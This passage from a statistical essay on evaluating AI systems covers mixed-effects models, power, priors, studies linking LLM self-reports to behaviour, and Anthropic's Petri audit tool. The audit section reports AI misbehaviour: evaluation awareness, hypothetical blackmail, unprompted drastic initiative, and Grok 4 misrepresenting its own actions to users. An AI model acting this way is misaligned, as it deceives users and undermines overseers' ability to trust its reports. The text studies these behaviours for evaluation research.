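A mixed-effects model can also estimate the effect of each individual system. It does not take the system's average at face value, but moves it towards the average of the whole group. When every system has the same amount of data,

estimated effect = reliability × (system's mean − overall mean)

Gemini 3 Pro's average originality was 0.44 above the overall mean. With 100 responses to each of ten prompts, the reliability is 0.97 and the estimate of its true lead is 0.43. If the same lead had come from one response to one prompt, the reliability would be 0.64 and the estimate 0.28. Pulling the estimate toward the mean in this way, called shrinkage, makes sense because an unusually high score is more likely to reflect good luck than bad.

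Estimates for systems with less data shrink more, which can change the ranking. Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can understate how much a truly unusual system differs from the rest.

The same idea applies to groups of tests. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) compared two classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) on several data sets. Analysing all the data sets together gave smaller estimation errors than averaging the results on each data set separately.

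### From words and faces to prompts

Clark warned in 1973 against treating a sample of words as if it were the whole language. Mixed-effects models with crossed effects address this problem. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, applied Clark's argument to a field where participants often respond to pictures of particular people who represent a whole ethnic group. Few researchers had accounted for the fact that other pictures might have given different results.

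Researchers often fail to account for their choice of stimuli because they average over them before running a test. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) describes a typical analysis in which a psychologist averages each participant's responses over all the faces in a group, then compares the averages with a t-test. The test allows for the choice of participants but not the choice of faces, which can produce far too many false positives. A researcher who averages over prompts and then runs a t-test on the system means makes the same mistake if the conclusion is meant to cover other prompts.

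A prompt's wording can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley gave GPT-4 random lists of 20 items, each either "mango" or "peach", and asked how many times "mango" appeared. GPT-4 was right on 48.2% of 500 lists when the question came before the list, and on 76.2% when it came after. The usual margin of error for the first figure is about 4 points, but this accounts only for the choice of lists, not the choice of wording.

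Haase and her colleagues treated systems and prompts as random when they calculated the variance shares, but as fixed in their significance tests. In those tests, the effect of prompts on fluency had an F ratio of 165.74. A claim about language models in general requires comparing the differences between prompts with the system-by-prompt interaction instead, which gives an F of 165.74/38.80, or about 4.3. The effect is still statistically significant, but the evidence for it is much weaker than in the original test.

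### Power when every system gets the same change

Researchers often want to know whether a change, such as a new instruction, affects behaviour. If every system responds both with and without the instruction, its usual level cancels out of the comparison. This makes an effect easier to detect than the effect of a fixed property such as size. What matters instead is how much the instruction's effect varies. With k systems and p prompts, all tested in both conditions,

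variance of the estimated effect = v_sd/k + v_pd/p + v_rest/(k × p)

where v_sd is the variance in the effect from system to system, v_pd is the variance from prompt to prompt, and v_rest is the remaining variance in the difference for one system on one prompt.

In the creative-tasks data, the "most creative person" prompt raised originality in all 12 systems compared with the plain request, by 0.40 points on average. The gain ranged from 0.11 for Qwen 3 235B to 0.87 for Grok 4.1, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The 95% interval for the average gain is 0.39 to 0.41 for these 12 systems and 0.24 to 0.56 for language models in general.

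*Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) gives power calculations for studies that sample both participants and stimuli. With few participants, power in such studies can level off below 1 however many stimuli are used. This is because the second and third terms in the formula approach zero as the number of prompts grows, but v_sd/k remains.

The next table is for an invented instruction that raises honesty ratings by 0.3 points on average. This effect varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.3. The remaining variance, v_rest, is 1.0, and v_pd is set to zero to keep the calculation simple. The test is a two-sided t-test on the systems' average changes.

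| Systems | Prompts | Responses in each condition | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 150 | 31% |
| 5 | 120 | 600 | 37% |
| 5 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 40% |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 73% |
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 95% |

With five systems, the chance of detecting this effect never exceeds 40%, however many prompts are used. With 20 systems, 30 prompts are enough for a 95% chance. If the effect varies between prompts, a study with few prompts has a similar limit, which adding systems will not remove.

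The limit disappears if the instruction affects every system equally, since v_sd is then zero, or if the claim is only about the systems tested. In an intermediate case, the effect always has the same direction but varies in size. *Power Contours* cites simulations of psychology experiments with such effects, in which power stayed almost constant when researchers used fewer participants and more trials. This may not hold with very few systems. The "most creative person" prompt helped all 12 systems, but with five systems whose gains varied as much, the power of a t-test would level off at about 76%.

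Psychology is also a poor guide to how much effects vary between AI systems. In a worked example from *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, differences in how participants responded to the experimental condition accounted for only 0.08% of the variance. In the creative-tasks study, differences in how systems responded to the prompts accounted for 12% of the variance in originality and 11% in fluency. A researcher who used the value from psychology to plan a study of AI systems could include far too few systems.

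### Estimates from five, seven and twelve systems

Mixed-effects models still estimate the variance between systems imprecisely when there are few systems. Haase and her colleagues give a 95% interval of 40.3% to 41.6% for the systems' share of the variance in originality, but they calculated it by redrawing responses within each combination of system and prompt, so the same 12 systems appeared every time. If system effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the variance between systems runs from half the estimate to nearly three times it. With the other components held at their estimated values, the systems' share could then be from about 26% to 67%. Removing Gemini 3 Pro alone would halve the variance between the systems' average originality scores.

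The upper end of the interval for the variance is nearly five times the estimate with seven systems and more than eight times with five. Two other studies from 2026 also had this few systems.

Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, gave five language models 607 mathematics problems, with five attempts at each, to test whether longer problems are harder. Their mixed-effects analysis gives each language model its own slope, the change in its failure rate as problems get longer. The average slope was 0.118 for each unit of log word count, with a standard error of 0.037. Because they had only five language models, they used the individual slopes to describe those five and did not claim that others would behave the same way.

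That caution was justified. They describe the variance of the slopes, 0.006, as very small, but it corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.08, about two-thirds of the average slope. Dividing the variance by the number of systems, five, gives 0.0012, which is most of the squared standard error of the average slope (0.0014). Adding problems would therefore barely improve the estimate. The reported p-value of 0.001 is also too low for so few systems, since a t-test with four degrees of freedom gives about 0.03.

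Cabrera and colleagues' model has no term for individual problems, so it treats five systems' failures on the same hard problem as independent evidence. They recommend that future work add crossed effects for problems.

In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) tested seven systems on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. As with originality and fluency, the sources of variance depended on the ability tested. Differences between systems made up 66.7% of the variance on tests of understanding but only 12.7% on tests of reasoning. On the reasoning tests, the largest share, 46.3%, came from different systems doing well on different benchmarks, so an average reasoning score would hide much of how the systems differed.

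Averaging over systems could also hide an effect. Language models split words into pieces called tokens, and some models use many more tokens than others for the same words in certain languages. On the reasoning tests, the average effect of this splitting was not clearly different from zero. But for a typical change in splitting, the effects on individual systems differed from that average by around 6 percentage points of accuracy, so some systems seemed much more sensitive to it than others. Uppadhyay and colleagues warn that, with only seven systems, the individual estimates are "aggressively shrunken by the prior", which means they depend heavily on an assumption made before seeing the data.

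### Bayesian models and the choice of prior

The Bayesian version of the mixed-effects model, usually called a Bayesian hierarchical model, can use the same equation but adds a prior, in which the researcher specifies in advance which values of the unknown quantities are plausible. HiBayES, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing AI evaluations, takes this approach. A Bayesian model uses many possible values of the variance between systems instead of a single estimate, and weights them by how well they fit both the data and the prior. Its intervals can therefore reflect the uncertainty about that variance.

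Uppadhyay and colleagues chose a Bayesian model partly because standard software often fails to fit so many interactions when there is little data on each. *LearnLM* (2024), a study of AI tutoring, also used Bayesian hierarchical regressions, in its case to compare named systems. They avoided pseudo-replication, which was a risk because each expert had assessed each system several times.

The disadvantage is that the prior can determine the result when there is little data. With five systems, the upper end of the 95% interval for the variance between systems is more than 20 times the lower end, so the prior has a lot of influence.

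Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) give a simulated example of a prior's influence in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, although they present it as an advantage of the Bayesian approach. Two systems take three tests. On the first, System A gets 100 of the 200 questions right and System B gets 115. Both get exactly half right on the other two, which have 10,000 and 20,000 questions. System B really is better, by 2.5 points on the first test. A bootstrap interval includes zero, whereas the Bayesian interval correctly favours B.

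However, their prior already favoured B. For each test, it had the weight of about 4,000 extra questions, of which A got 50% right and B got 52.5% right. Changing only the prior changes the conclusion:

| Prior | 95% interval for B's lead in average accuracy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Favours B, as in the original example | 0.3 to 2.1 points | B is better |
| Treats A and B alike | −0.8 to 1.0 points | Unclear |
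| Favours A by the same amount | −1.9 points to just below zero | A is better |

The last two rows are approximate and use the same test results. In the last row, the analysis favours A even though B got more questions right. Few researchers would choose a prior as strong as the one in this example, and Longjohn and colleagues used a much vaguer one to analyse a real image benchmark. But a weaker prior can also have a large effect when there are only five systems.

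Researchers disagree about whether the benefits are worth this risk. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents software for analysing small AI evaluations, uses mainly non-Bayesian methods but concedes that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods. Researchers who use a Bayesian model can check how much their conclusion depends on the prior by repeating the analysis with several reasonable priors. If the conclusion changes, the study needs more systems or a narrower claim.

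## Personality and behaviour in twelve models

Personality psychologists disagreed about averaging long before anyone rated AI systems. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed decades of research and found people's behaviour much less consistent than the idea of a personality trait implies. Behaviour in one situation usually correlated at only 0.1 to 0.3 with behaviour in another, and questionnaires predicted behaviour about as poorly. Psychologists who defended traits did so mainly by averaging behaviour over many occasions. A 2025 study of twelve language models seems to repeat Mischel's finding, but its main analysis relies on the kind of variation that averaging would remove.

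### Averaging over occasions and over situations

Seymour Epstein (1979), in *The Stability of Behavior*, argued that correlations had been low because researchers measured behaviour only once. A single act depends on mood, tiredness and luck, so it is a poor guide to what someone is usually like. Epstein ran four studies with students, using self-ratings, ratings by other people and counts of actual behaviour. In one, students recorded their most pleasant and most unpleasant experience every day for about a month, and Epstein compared odd-numbered days with even-numbered ones. Correlations between single days were typically below 0.3, but correlations between averages over about two weeks were often above 0.8. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts a similar increase, from 0.25 for single days to 0.82 for averages of 14.

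*Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses* (Diener and Larsen, 1984) found the same pattern in 42 people, using responses from 3,512 occasions, or about 84 per person. People's average levels were consistent, even though their single responses rarely were. Average behaviour also matches what people say about themselves more closely than single behaviours do. In later studies that sampled behaviour repeatedly, questionnaire scores correlated with average behaviour at 0.42 to 0.56.

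In *Beyond Déjà Vu in the Search for Cross-Situational Consistency*, Mischel and Peake (1982) replied that Epstein had mostly shown that people behave similarly when the same situation recurs. They observed 63 college students on 19 measures of conscientiousness, such as attending class and handing in work on time. Averaging over occasions raised the correlation between measurements of the same behaviour at different times from 0.29 to 0.65, but raised the correlation between different behaviours only from 0.08 to 0.13.

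These averaged figures imply that roughly 13% of the variance reflects a general tendency to be conscientious and 35% is noise that remains after averaging. The other 52% is lasting but specific to one behaviour, as with a student who never misses a class but always hands in essays late. Averaging over more occasions makes this pattern clearer, but averaging over different behaviours hides it.

Epstein and Mischel could therefore both be right. With an average correlation of 0.13, the mean of 19 measures would correlate at 0.74 with the mean of another 19, which makes it a fairly reliable measure of general conscientiousness, but it would correlate at only 0.31 with any one new behaviour. Mischel (2004) later described the consistency of personality as a stable pattern of variation in behaviour from one situation to another.

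For AI systems, repeated runs correspond to occasions and prompts to situations. Two systems might have the same average sycophancy even if one flatters people about their poems and the other gives in to them on factual questions. Averaging over repeated runs would make this difference easier to see, but averaging over prompts would remove it. What to average over depends on whether the researcher wants to compare the systems in general or predict what they will do in a particular situation.

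### Six traits and five tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether language models behave as they describe themselves. Twelve instruction-tuned models (trained to follow users' requests) filled in two questionnaires designed for people. One measures the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood). The other measures self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour in pursuit of a goal. The models then did tasks that gave five behavioural scores.

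| Behaviour | What the model did | What a higher score means |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, gaining points until it hit a bad card | More cards |
| Stereotyping | Assigned words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups | A stronger bias |
| Overconfidence | Answered factual questions and rated its confidence in each answer | Confidence further above accuracy |
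| Inconsistency | Rated its confidence in the same answers again | Less agreement between the two ratings |
| Sycophancy | Answered moral dilemmas, then answered again after a user took the opposite view | More changed answers |

Han and colleagues ran each questionnaire and task 27 times, three times for each combination of three temperatures and three system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message). The system prompts hardly differed. One was empty, one told the model that it was a helpful assistant, and one told it to respond to instructions.

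Han and colleagues used research on people to set an expected direction for nearly every pairing of a trait with a behaviour. For example, more agreeable people should be more likely to give in to others, and more conscientious people should take fewer risks. They then checked how often the models' results matched. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the expected direction, where chance would give 50%. They conclude that models' self-reports do not reliably predict their behaviour and are a poor substitute for testing it.

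### What varied in each regression

Han and colleagues fitted a separate mixed-effects model for each language model and each task, so each analysis used only one language model's runs, up to 27 of them. The analysis therefore tests whether a language model was more sycophantic in runs where it rated itself as slightly more agreeable, not whether language models that rate themselves as more agreeable than others are also more sycophantic.

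The equivalent study in humans would involve testing one person 27 times to see whether she conforms more on days when she feels more agreeable. Trait psychology is mainly about differences between people, and Epstein averaged over days to remove this daily variation.

There is even less reason to expect a correlation between runs of a language model. The questionnaires and tasks took place in separate conversations, matched only by their settings. A person's mood can affect both a questionnaire and a task on the same day, but chance variation in a model's answers in one conversation cannot affect its answers in another. Only the settings could affect both, and the analysis included terms for the effects of the system prompt and temperature on behaviour.

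Instruction tuning made this problem worse by making self-reports more stable. In an earlier part of the study, Big Five scores varied 40% less in six instruction-tuned models than in the same models before tuning. Han and colleagues took this stability as a reason to expect the scores to predict behaviour. It is a good reason when comparing models, but within one model the scores then vary little, which limits what they can predict.

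Suppose model A rates its agreeableness at about 4.5 and gives in on about 60% of dilemmas, while model B rates itself at about 3.5 and gives in on about 30%. If both models' scores vary slightly at random from run to run, each within-model regression is equally likely to have a positive or negative slope. Across many such models, agreement with the expected direction would average about 50%, even if self-reported agreeableness perfectly predicted which models were more sycophantic.

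Someone using a questionnaire to choose a safer model needs to know how models differ. Han and colleagues plotted each model's average score but did not base their tests on these averages. With 12 models, a correlation has to be at least 0.58 to reach p < 0.05. If the true correlation were 0.2, which would be respectable for a broad personality trait in people, a test on 12 averages would have only about a 9% chance of detecting it.

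### Two explanations for an average near 50%

Within models, an average agreement of about 50% could mean that traits have no relation to behaviour. It could also mean that the relations are real but about half of them run in the opposite direction from those in people. Counting only the directions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The number of significant results is more informative. The published percentages for each trait fit whole numbers of results from 12 models and five tasks, such as 19 of 60 for openness. If these counts are right, 84 of 350 associations were significant, 44 of them in the expected direction. With sound tests and no real relations, only about 17 or 18 would be significant by chance. Either many of the relations are real or the tests produce significant results too often.

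Han and colleagues also report results for groups of models, which show how averaging could hide real relations. In this selection, bold type marks p < 0.05. The scales differ between rows, so only signs and significance can be compared across rows.

| Trait and behaviour | Expected sign | All 12 models | Six small | Six large | Four Llama | Four Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and sycophancy | + | 0.91 | **−10.46** | **6.61** | −2.90 | −1.80 |
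| Neuroticism and sycophancy | + | **−5.41** | **−6.55** | 2.64 | **−5.72** | −0.41 |
| Neuroticism and stereotyping | + | 0.06 | **0.14** | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Conscientiousness and overconfidence | − | **3.75** | **4.40** | 2.21 | 4.90 | **−3.12** |
| Self-regulation and overconfidence | − | **−0.15** | **−0.20** | −0.05 | **−0.34** | **−0.15** |

Self-reported agreeableness was associated with less sycophancy in the small models and more in the large ones. Both results are significant, but the association almost disappears when all 12 models are taken together. Among the small models, neuroticism was related to stereotyping as expected, but its relation to sycophancy was the opposite of what was expected. Averaging over models or behaviours could therefore hide these differences.

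The last row is the most consistent. Higher self-regulation went with less overconfidence in every group, as it does in people, and four of the five results are significant. This could be a real relation that the overall figure of 52% hides. But the groups overlap, so the five results are not independent, and this row stands out partly because there were 30 to choose from.

Any of these results could plausibly be due to chance. Of the 150 coefficients in the full table, 32 are significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce seven or eight. But the significance tests may be too lenient. The appendix mentions no term for the individual model in these group regressions. Without one, the analysis would treat all 162 runs of the six small models as independent, which is pseudo-replication. A single model that rated itself as unusually agreeable and rarely changed its answers could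 then produce most of the −10.46.

The separate analyses of each model have a milder form of this problem. The 27 runs came from only nine combinations of system prompt and temperature. If some combinations shift both the questionnaire scores and the behaviour, the number of independent observations is closer to nine than 27. A correlation must reach 0.67 to be significant with nine observations, but only 0.38 with 27. Han and colleagues also don't mention any correction for testing hundreds of associations.

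The data rule out the possibility that every trait has a true within-model correlation of 0.2 with behaviour in the expected direction. If that were so, 27 independent runs would give the right sign about 84% of the time, but average agreement across the six traits was about 54%. The relations between traits and behaviour within these models therefore do not generally resemble those found across people.

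Han and colleagues released their data, which makes a better test possible. For each pairing of a trait and a behaviour, one could count how many of the 12 models show a relation with the same sign, regardless of which sign was expected. If there were no relation, the signs would usually split fairly evenly, whereas a real relation that differs from the human one would have the same sign in most models. A relation that changes direction from model to model would still look like chance on this test, and detecting it would take more runs of each model.

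### Agreement by trait and by model

Agreement with the expected direction ranged from 45% for neuroticism to 62% for agreeableness. Each percentage summarises at most 60 results, so coin flips would produce a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points between traits, and the actual standard deviation was 6. These results are not good evidence that self-reported agreeableness is more useful than self-reported neuroticism.

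The differences between models were larger. Agreement was between 43% and 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B was significantly above 50%. Of the 30 pairings, 28 had an expected direction, so 82% corresponds to 23 of 28.

These 28 results are not independent, because all the results for one task use the same behavioural scores and the six traits tend to rise and fall together. If they were 28 independent coin flips, a result that good would be very unlikely, even for the best of 12 models. If they were equivalent to only ten independent flips, the best of 12 models would reach at least eight out of ten by chance about half the time.

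Han and colleagues partly allowed for this when they calculated the 95% intervals. They computed one interval with a bootstrap that resampled whole traits or whole tasks, and another that treated every result as independent, then reported the wider of the two. A bootstrap is not very reliable with only six traits or five tasks to resample. Neither method resampled the models, so the intervals apply only to these 12.

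### Twelve models from six developers

Four of the 12 models belong to Meta's Llama family and four to Alibaba's Qwen family. The other four, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, come from different developers. Models in a family often share training data and methods, and sometimes one model starts from another's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). If this makes them behave similarly, the eight Llama and Qwen models provide less information about language models in general than eight unrelated models would.

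In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) measured how closely models are related from their output alone. They had models continue the same short texts many times, and compared the continuations with a formula that geneticists use to measure the distance between populations. Family trees built from these distances largely matched the known relationships among 111 open and 45 closed models. The distances also predicted how well models did on benchmarks, which suggests that related models share abilities as well as habits of wording.

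Weights can provide more direct evidence. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Sally Zhu, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested whether two models had started from separate random weights. Among 210 pairs of open models, they correctly identified every pair that shared an origin. They also traced how developers had cut down Llama 3.1 8B to create the starting point for Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models in Han and colleagues' study.

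Two models can pass such a test without being independent in the sense that matters here, because models with separate starting weights may still have learned from the same websites or from text written by the same older model. The tests also require the models' weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish for Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o.

A simple formula shows how much similarity within families could matter. Suppose that any two models in the same family have a correlation of ρ in their scores, and models in different families have none. For estimating an average over language models in general, the effective number of models is

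12² / (12 + 24ρ)

The 24 is the number of ordered pairs of different models within the same family, 12 for each of the two families of four. With ρ = 0.5, the 12 models are equivalent to six independent ones. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to only four, fewer than the number of developers, because Llama and Qwen make up two-thirds of the average.

The loss is usually smaller for a correlation between two scores, such as agreeableness and sycophancy, because it depends on both scores being similar within families. Here ρ is roughly the product of the two similarities. If each similarity is 0.5, ρ is 0.25 and the 12 models give about as much information as eight independent ones. If each is 0.8, they give about as much as five. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured ρ for these traits. In the chat benchmarks, though, Anand found that judges from different families disagreed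 about twice as much as judges from the same family.

Biologists have the same problem when they compare species, because closely related species inherit many of the same features. They use regressions that give less weight to similarities between close relatives, and distances like those from PhyloLM could allow the same for language models. A cruder solution is to average the models in each family first. That would leave six points in this study and hide real differences within families, such as those between Qwen's smallest and largest models.

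### Questionnaires about one behaviour

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up from June 2026, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues tested whether the questionnaires were the problem. They note that even in people, correlations between Big Five traits and specific behaviours rarely exceed 0.20. They compared the Big Five with a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behaviour, which asks what someone intends to do in a particular situation. For example, an item might ask whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game, rather than whether it is cautious in general. In people, such intentions have an average correlation of about 0.47 with behaviour.

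The study tested 11 language models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. It also varied whether the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, and whether the model was given a persona to act out. Each questionnaire about intentions came in two versions with opposite policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. Together, these variations gave about 54 runs per model. The models were not told to act consistently with their answers.

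When the questionnaire and task shared a conversation, the specific questionnaire predicted behaviour fairly well.

| Task | Correlation with the specific questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 |

The average correlation was 0.25 over all four tasks and 0.40 without the implicit bias task. Kocielnik and colleagues argue that the negative correlation for implicit bias, −0.59, fits the theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But the human studies they cite usually find a weak positive correlation, about 0.15 to 0.25, so −0.59 is not typical of people. Averaging it with the other three correlations mostly makes a strong relation look weaker.

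The models also differed greatly, with average correlations ranging from −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The overall correlation was 0.25, and its 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.28 reflects little of this variation. If the 11 models are treated as a random sample of language models, the interval becomes roughly −0.04 to 0.46. Kocielnik and colleagues do report checking their results by resampling models. The true uncertainty may be larger still because at least three developers supplied two models each, although the two Claude models were at opposite ends of the range.

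The Big Five predicted almost nothing in the same conditions. Only three of 88 correlations were significant at the 5% level, slightly fewer than chance would produce, and only one of those had the expected direction. If personality traits had real but opposite relations with behaviour in different models, many of these correlations should have been significant too. Overly lenient tests are a more likely explanation for most of the earlier study's 24%. The comparison is imperfect because the follow-up used a partly different set of models and examined only two traits for each task.

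When the questionnaire and the task share a conversation, the specific questionnaire has a large advantage because the model's earlier answers are in its context during the task. A model that has just answered that it would turn over few cards may do so simply to stay consistent. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore repeated the test with separate conversations, which is closer to how a developer would use a questionnaire to predict later behaviour. The correlation for sycophancy disappeared, but implicit bias and, to some extent, honesty remained predictable.

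The difference depended on how stable the behaviour was. Across separate conversations with matching settings, implicit bias was almost perfectly reproducible, honesty was partly reproducible and sycophancy was not, and no questionnaire can predict variation that does not recur. Averaging over more runs could still give a precise estimate of how sycophantic each model usually is. That would help to compare models, but it would not explain why one run differed from another.

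Personas offer a stronger test of whether self-descriptions affect behaviour, because the researcher changes the description instead of relying on chance variation. In the 2025 study, an agreeable persona greatly increased self-reported agreeableness under all three wordings. Its association with sycophancy ranged from slightly negative to moderately positive across the wordings, and was significant for at least one. A persona with strong self-regulation had no significant effect on risk-taking. However, the analysis combined all 12 models, so opposite effects in different models could have offset each other.

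In the follow-up, personas made models' self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not make their behaviour match those reports. Together, the persona experiments are better evidence than the 2025 correlations that a model can describe itself differently without acting differently. They support the warning against relying on personality questionnaires, but the follow-up narrows it, since a questionnaire about one behaviour can be informative if the behaviour is stable or the answers remain in the conversation.

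Neither study's main analysis tests whether questionnaires can identify which models are more sycophantic or take more risks. Testing this would require averaging each model's answers and behaviour over many runs and prompts, as Epstein did with people, and then comparing the averages across models. For 80% power, such a study would need about 34 independent models if the true correlation were 0.47, the human figure for specific intentions, and about 194 if it were 0.20, as with broad personality traits.

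## Behaviour audits that score many traits at once

Before a developer releases a new model, safety researchers want to know whether it deceives users, flatters them or helps with crimes. Automated audits now score dozens of such traits from the same conversations. Averaging the scores over traits, as well as over prompts and raters, works well when a change affects most traits in the same direction, but it can hide a change that affects only one.

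### How Petri scores a system

Petri is an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released in October 2025. The researcher supplies a short description of a scenario, called a seed. In one seed, a hospital's AI system has to read patient files and finds a memo revealing that administrators shut down systems that favour expensive treatments. An auditor model turns the seed into a full conversation, playing the user and inventing the files and tools the scenario needs. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores the system under test from 1 to 10 on each of 36 traits.

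Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) gives results for 14 systems and 111 seeds. Five models each served as auditor and as judge, so each system had 555 conversations, each scored by five judges. This makes 2,775 scores per system on each trait, and about 1.4 million in total. Averaging reduces these to 504 means, one for each system and trait. The systems face the same seeds but different prompts, because the auditor adapts its messages to each system's replies. Chance differences in how conversations develop therefore add noise that does not cancel when systems are compared.

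The broadest of the 36 traits, "misaligned behavior", serves as an overall score. The judge assigns it directly, as a catch-all for anything that might be concerning, rather than by averaging the other traits. A plain average of all 36 would make little sense, since two of them (being admirable and being fun) are good qualities. According to *Scorer*, part of the tool's documentation, a few others rate the audit itself, for example by scoring whether the auditor failed to set up a proper test.

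With a direct overall score, one serious act can earn a 10 however harmless the rest of the conversation was. But nobody has specified how much each behaviour counts, so judges may weigh them differently. Judges can also favour particular systems. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but agreed more closely with those judges about other models. If only one judge in five has such a bias, averaging leaves a fifth of it in the result.

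Anthropic then averages the scores over seeds, which can hide rare but serious behaviour. Suppose a system attempts blackmail in 1% of its conversations, scoring 10 in those and 1 in the rest. Its average score for blackmail is 1.09. In an average over all 36 traits, the blackmail would raise the result by 0.0025. In a closer study of whistleblowing, where a system reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative, Anthropic avoided this problem by counting only the conversations that the judge scored 9 or 10.

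Averages also depend on the mix of seeds, because many seeds aren't designed to bring out a given behaviour. Anthropic therefore recommends comparing systems with one another and not reading much into the absolute scores.

### Traits that rank systems differently

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tests newer models with 181 seeds, two auditors and three judges, which gives each system 1,086 scores on each trait. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than recent Claude models on evaluation awareness, which in practice means how often a system says it is being tested. The GPT models were the least likely to take drastic steps that nobody had asked for, a trait called unprompted initiative.

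Evaluation awareness matters more than its weight in an average suggests, because a system that recognises a test may behave better than usual. A poor score on this trait therefore casts doubt on good scores for the others. In Anthropic's internal version of the audit, Claude Mythos Preview had the best score for misaligned behaviour, about 1.4 out of 10, but showed about 30% more evaluation awareness than Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the model's system card.

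Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, in May 2026, as Mitchell reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026). Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 traits and more than 170 seeds for the current version. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* recommends checking for evaluation awareness, unrealistic scenarios and auditor failures before interpreting the other scores.

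In a trial on ten systems, Anthropic tested two ways to make the conversations more realistic. Together, the changes cut evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, while misaligned behaviour stayed about the same in most systems. Anyone who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that the changes did little. Unprompted initiative also fell in several systems. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers concluded that this was probably because some systems missed the opportunities to misbehave, which had become less obvious, rather than because their behaviour had improved.

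Even separate averages for each trait cannot show whether two traits appeared in the same conversations. For example, Grok 4 often took unprompted initiative and then misrepresented what it had done when the user asked about it.

Averaging can also hide changes in opposite directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers many safety tests besides the audit. On the standard ones, the model was broadly comparable to its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. But in tests with longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. When it worked as an agent, it helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but refused malicious requests least often. An average of these last two results could look unremarkable, although both may come from a large increase in the model's willingness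 to do what users ask.

### The arithmetic for six traits

Suppose that a researcher tests how a new instruction affects six traits. The errors in the six estimates are independent and have the same standard error. Dividing each estimated effect by its standard error gives a z-score, which is significant at the 5% level if it is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For the average of m traits,

z of the average = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_m) / √m

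If the instruction changes sycophancy by 3 standard errors and does not change the other five traits, the average has a z-score of 3/√6, or 1.22, which is not significant. The test for sycophancy alone is significant, even after correcting for six tests raises the threshold to 2.64. If the instruction instead changes every trait by 1.5 standard errors, the average has a z-score of 9/√6, or 3.67, which is strong evidence of an effect even though no single trait is significant.

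Effects of opposite sign cancel, so the researcher has to reverse the scores of good traits before averaging them with bad ones.

Independent errors are unlikely in an audit, because all the scores come from the same conversations. If the errors on every pair of traits have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

z of the average = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_m) / √(m × (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

With ρ = 0.5, the z-score falls from 1.22 to 0.65 when only sycophancy changes, and from 3.67 to 1.96 when all six traits change. The second result is then barely significant.

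In a real study, noise would make the estimates larger or smaller than the true effects. The next table shows how often each approach would detect true effects of these sizes.

| True effect | Correlation of errors | Average is significant | At least one affected trait passes its corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard errors on one trait | 0 | 23% | 64% |
| 3 standard errors on one trait | 0.5 | 10% | 64% |
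| 1.5 standard errors on all six | 0 | 96% | 56% |
| 1.5 standard errors on all six | 0.5 | 50% | 38% |

The choice between testing the average and testing single traits depends on how many traits the researcher expects to change. If the errors are independent, the average has a larger z-score than any single trait when at least three of the six change equally. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, at least five have to change. Adding traits at that correlation does not help much, because an average of 36 traits is only about as precise as an average of two independent ones.

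### The halo effect

Some correlation between traits is real, since a system that deceives users may well flatter them too. But raters can also create correlations. In the halo effect, a rater's overall impression of a response influences the scores for separate traits, so the scores correlate more strongly than the traits do.

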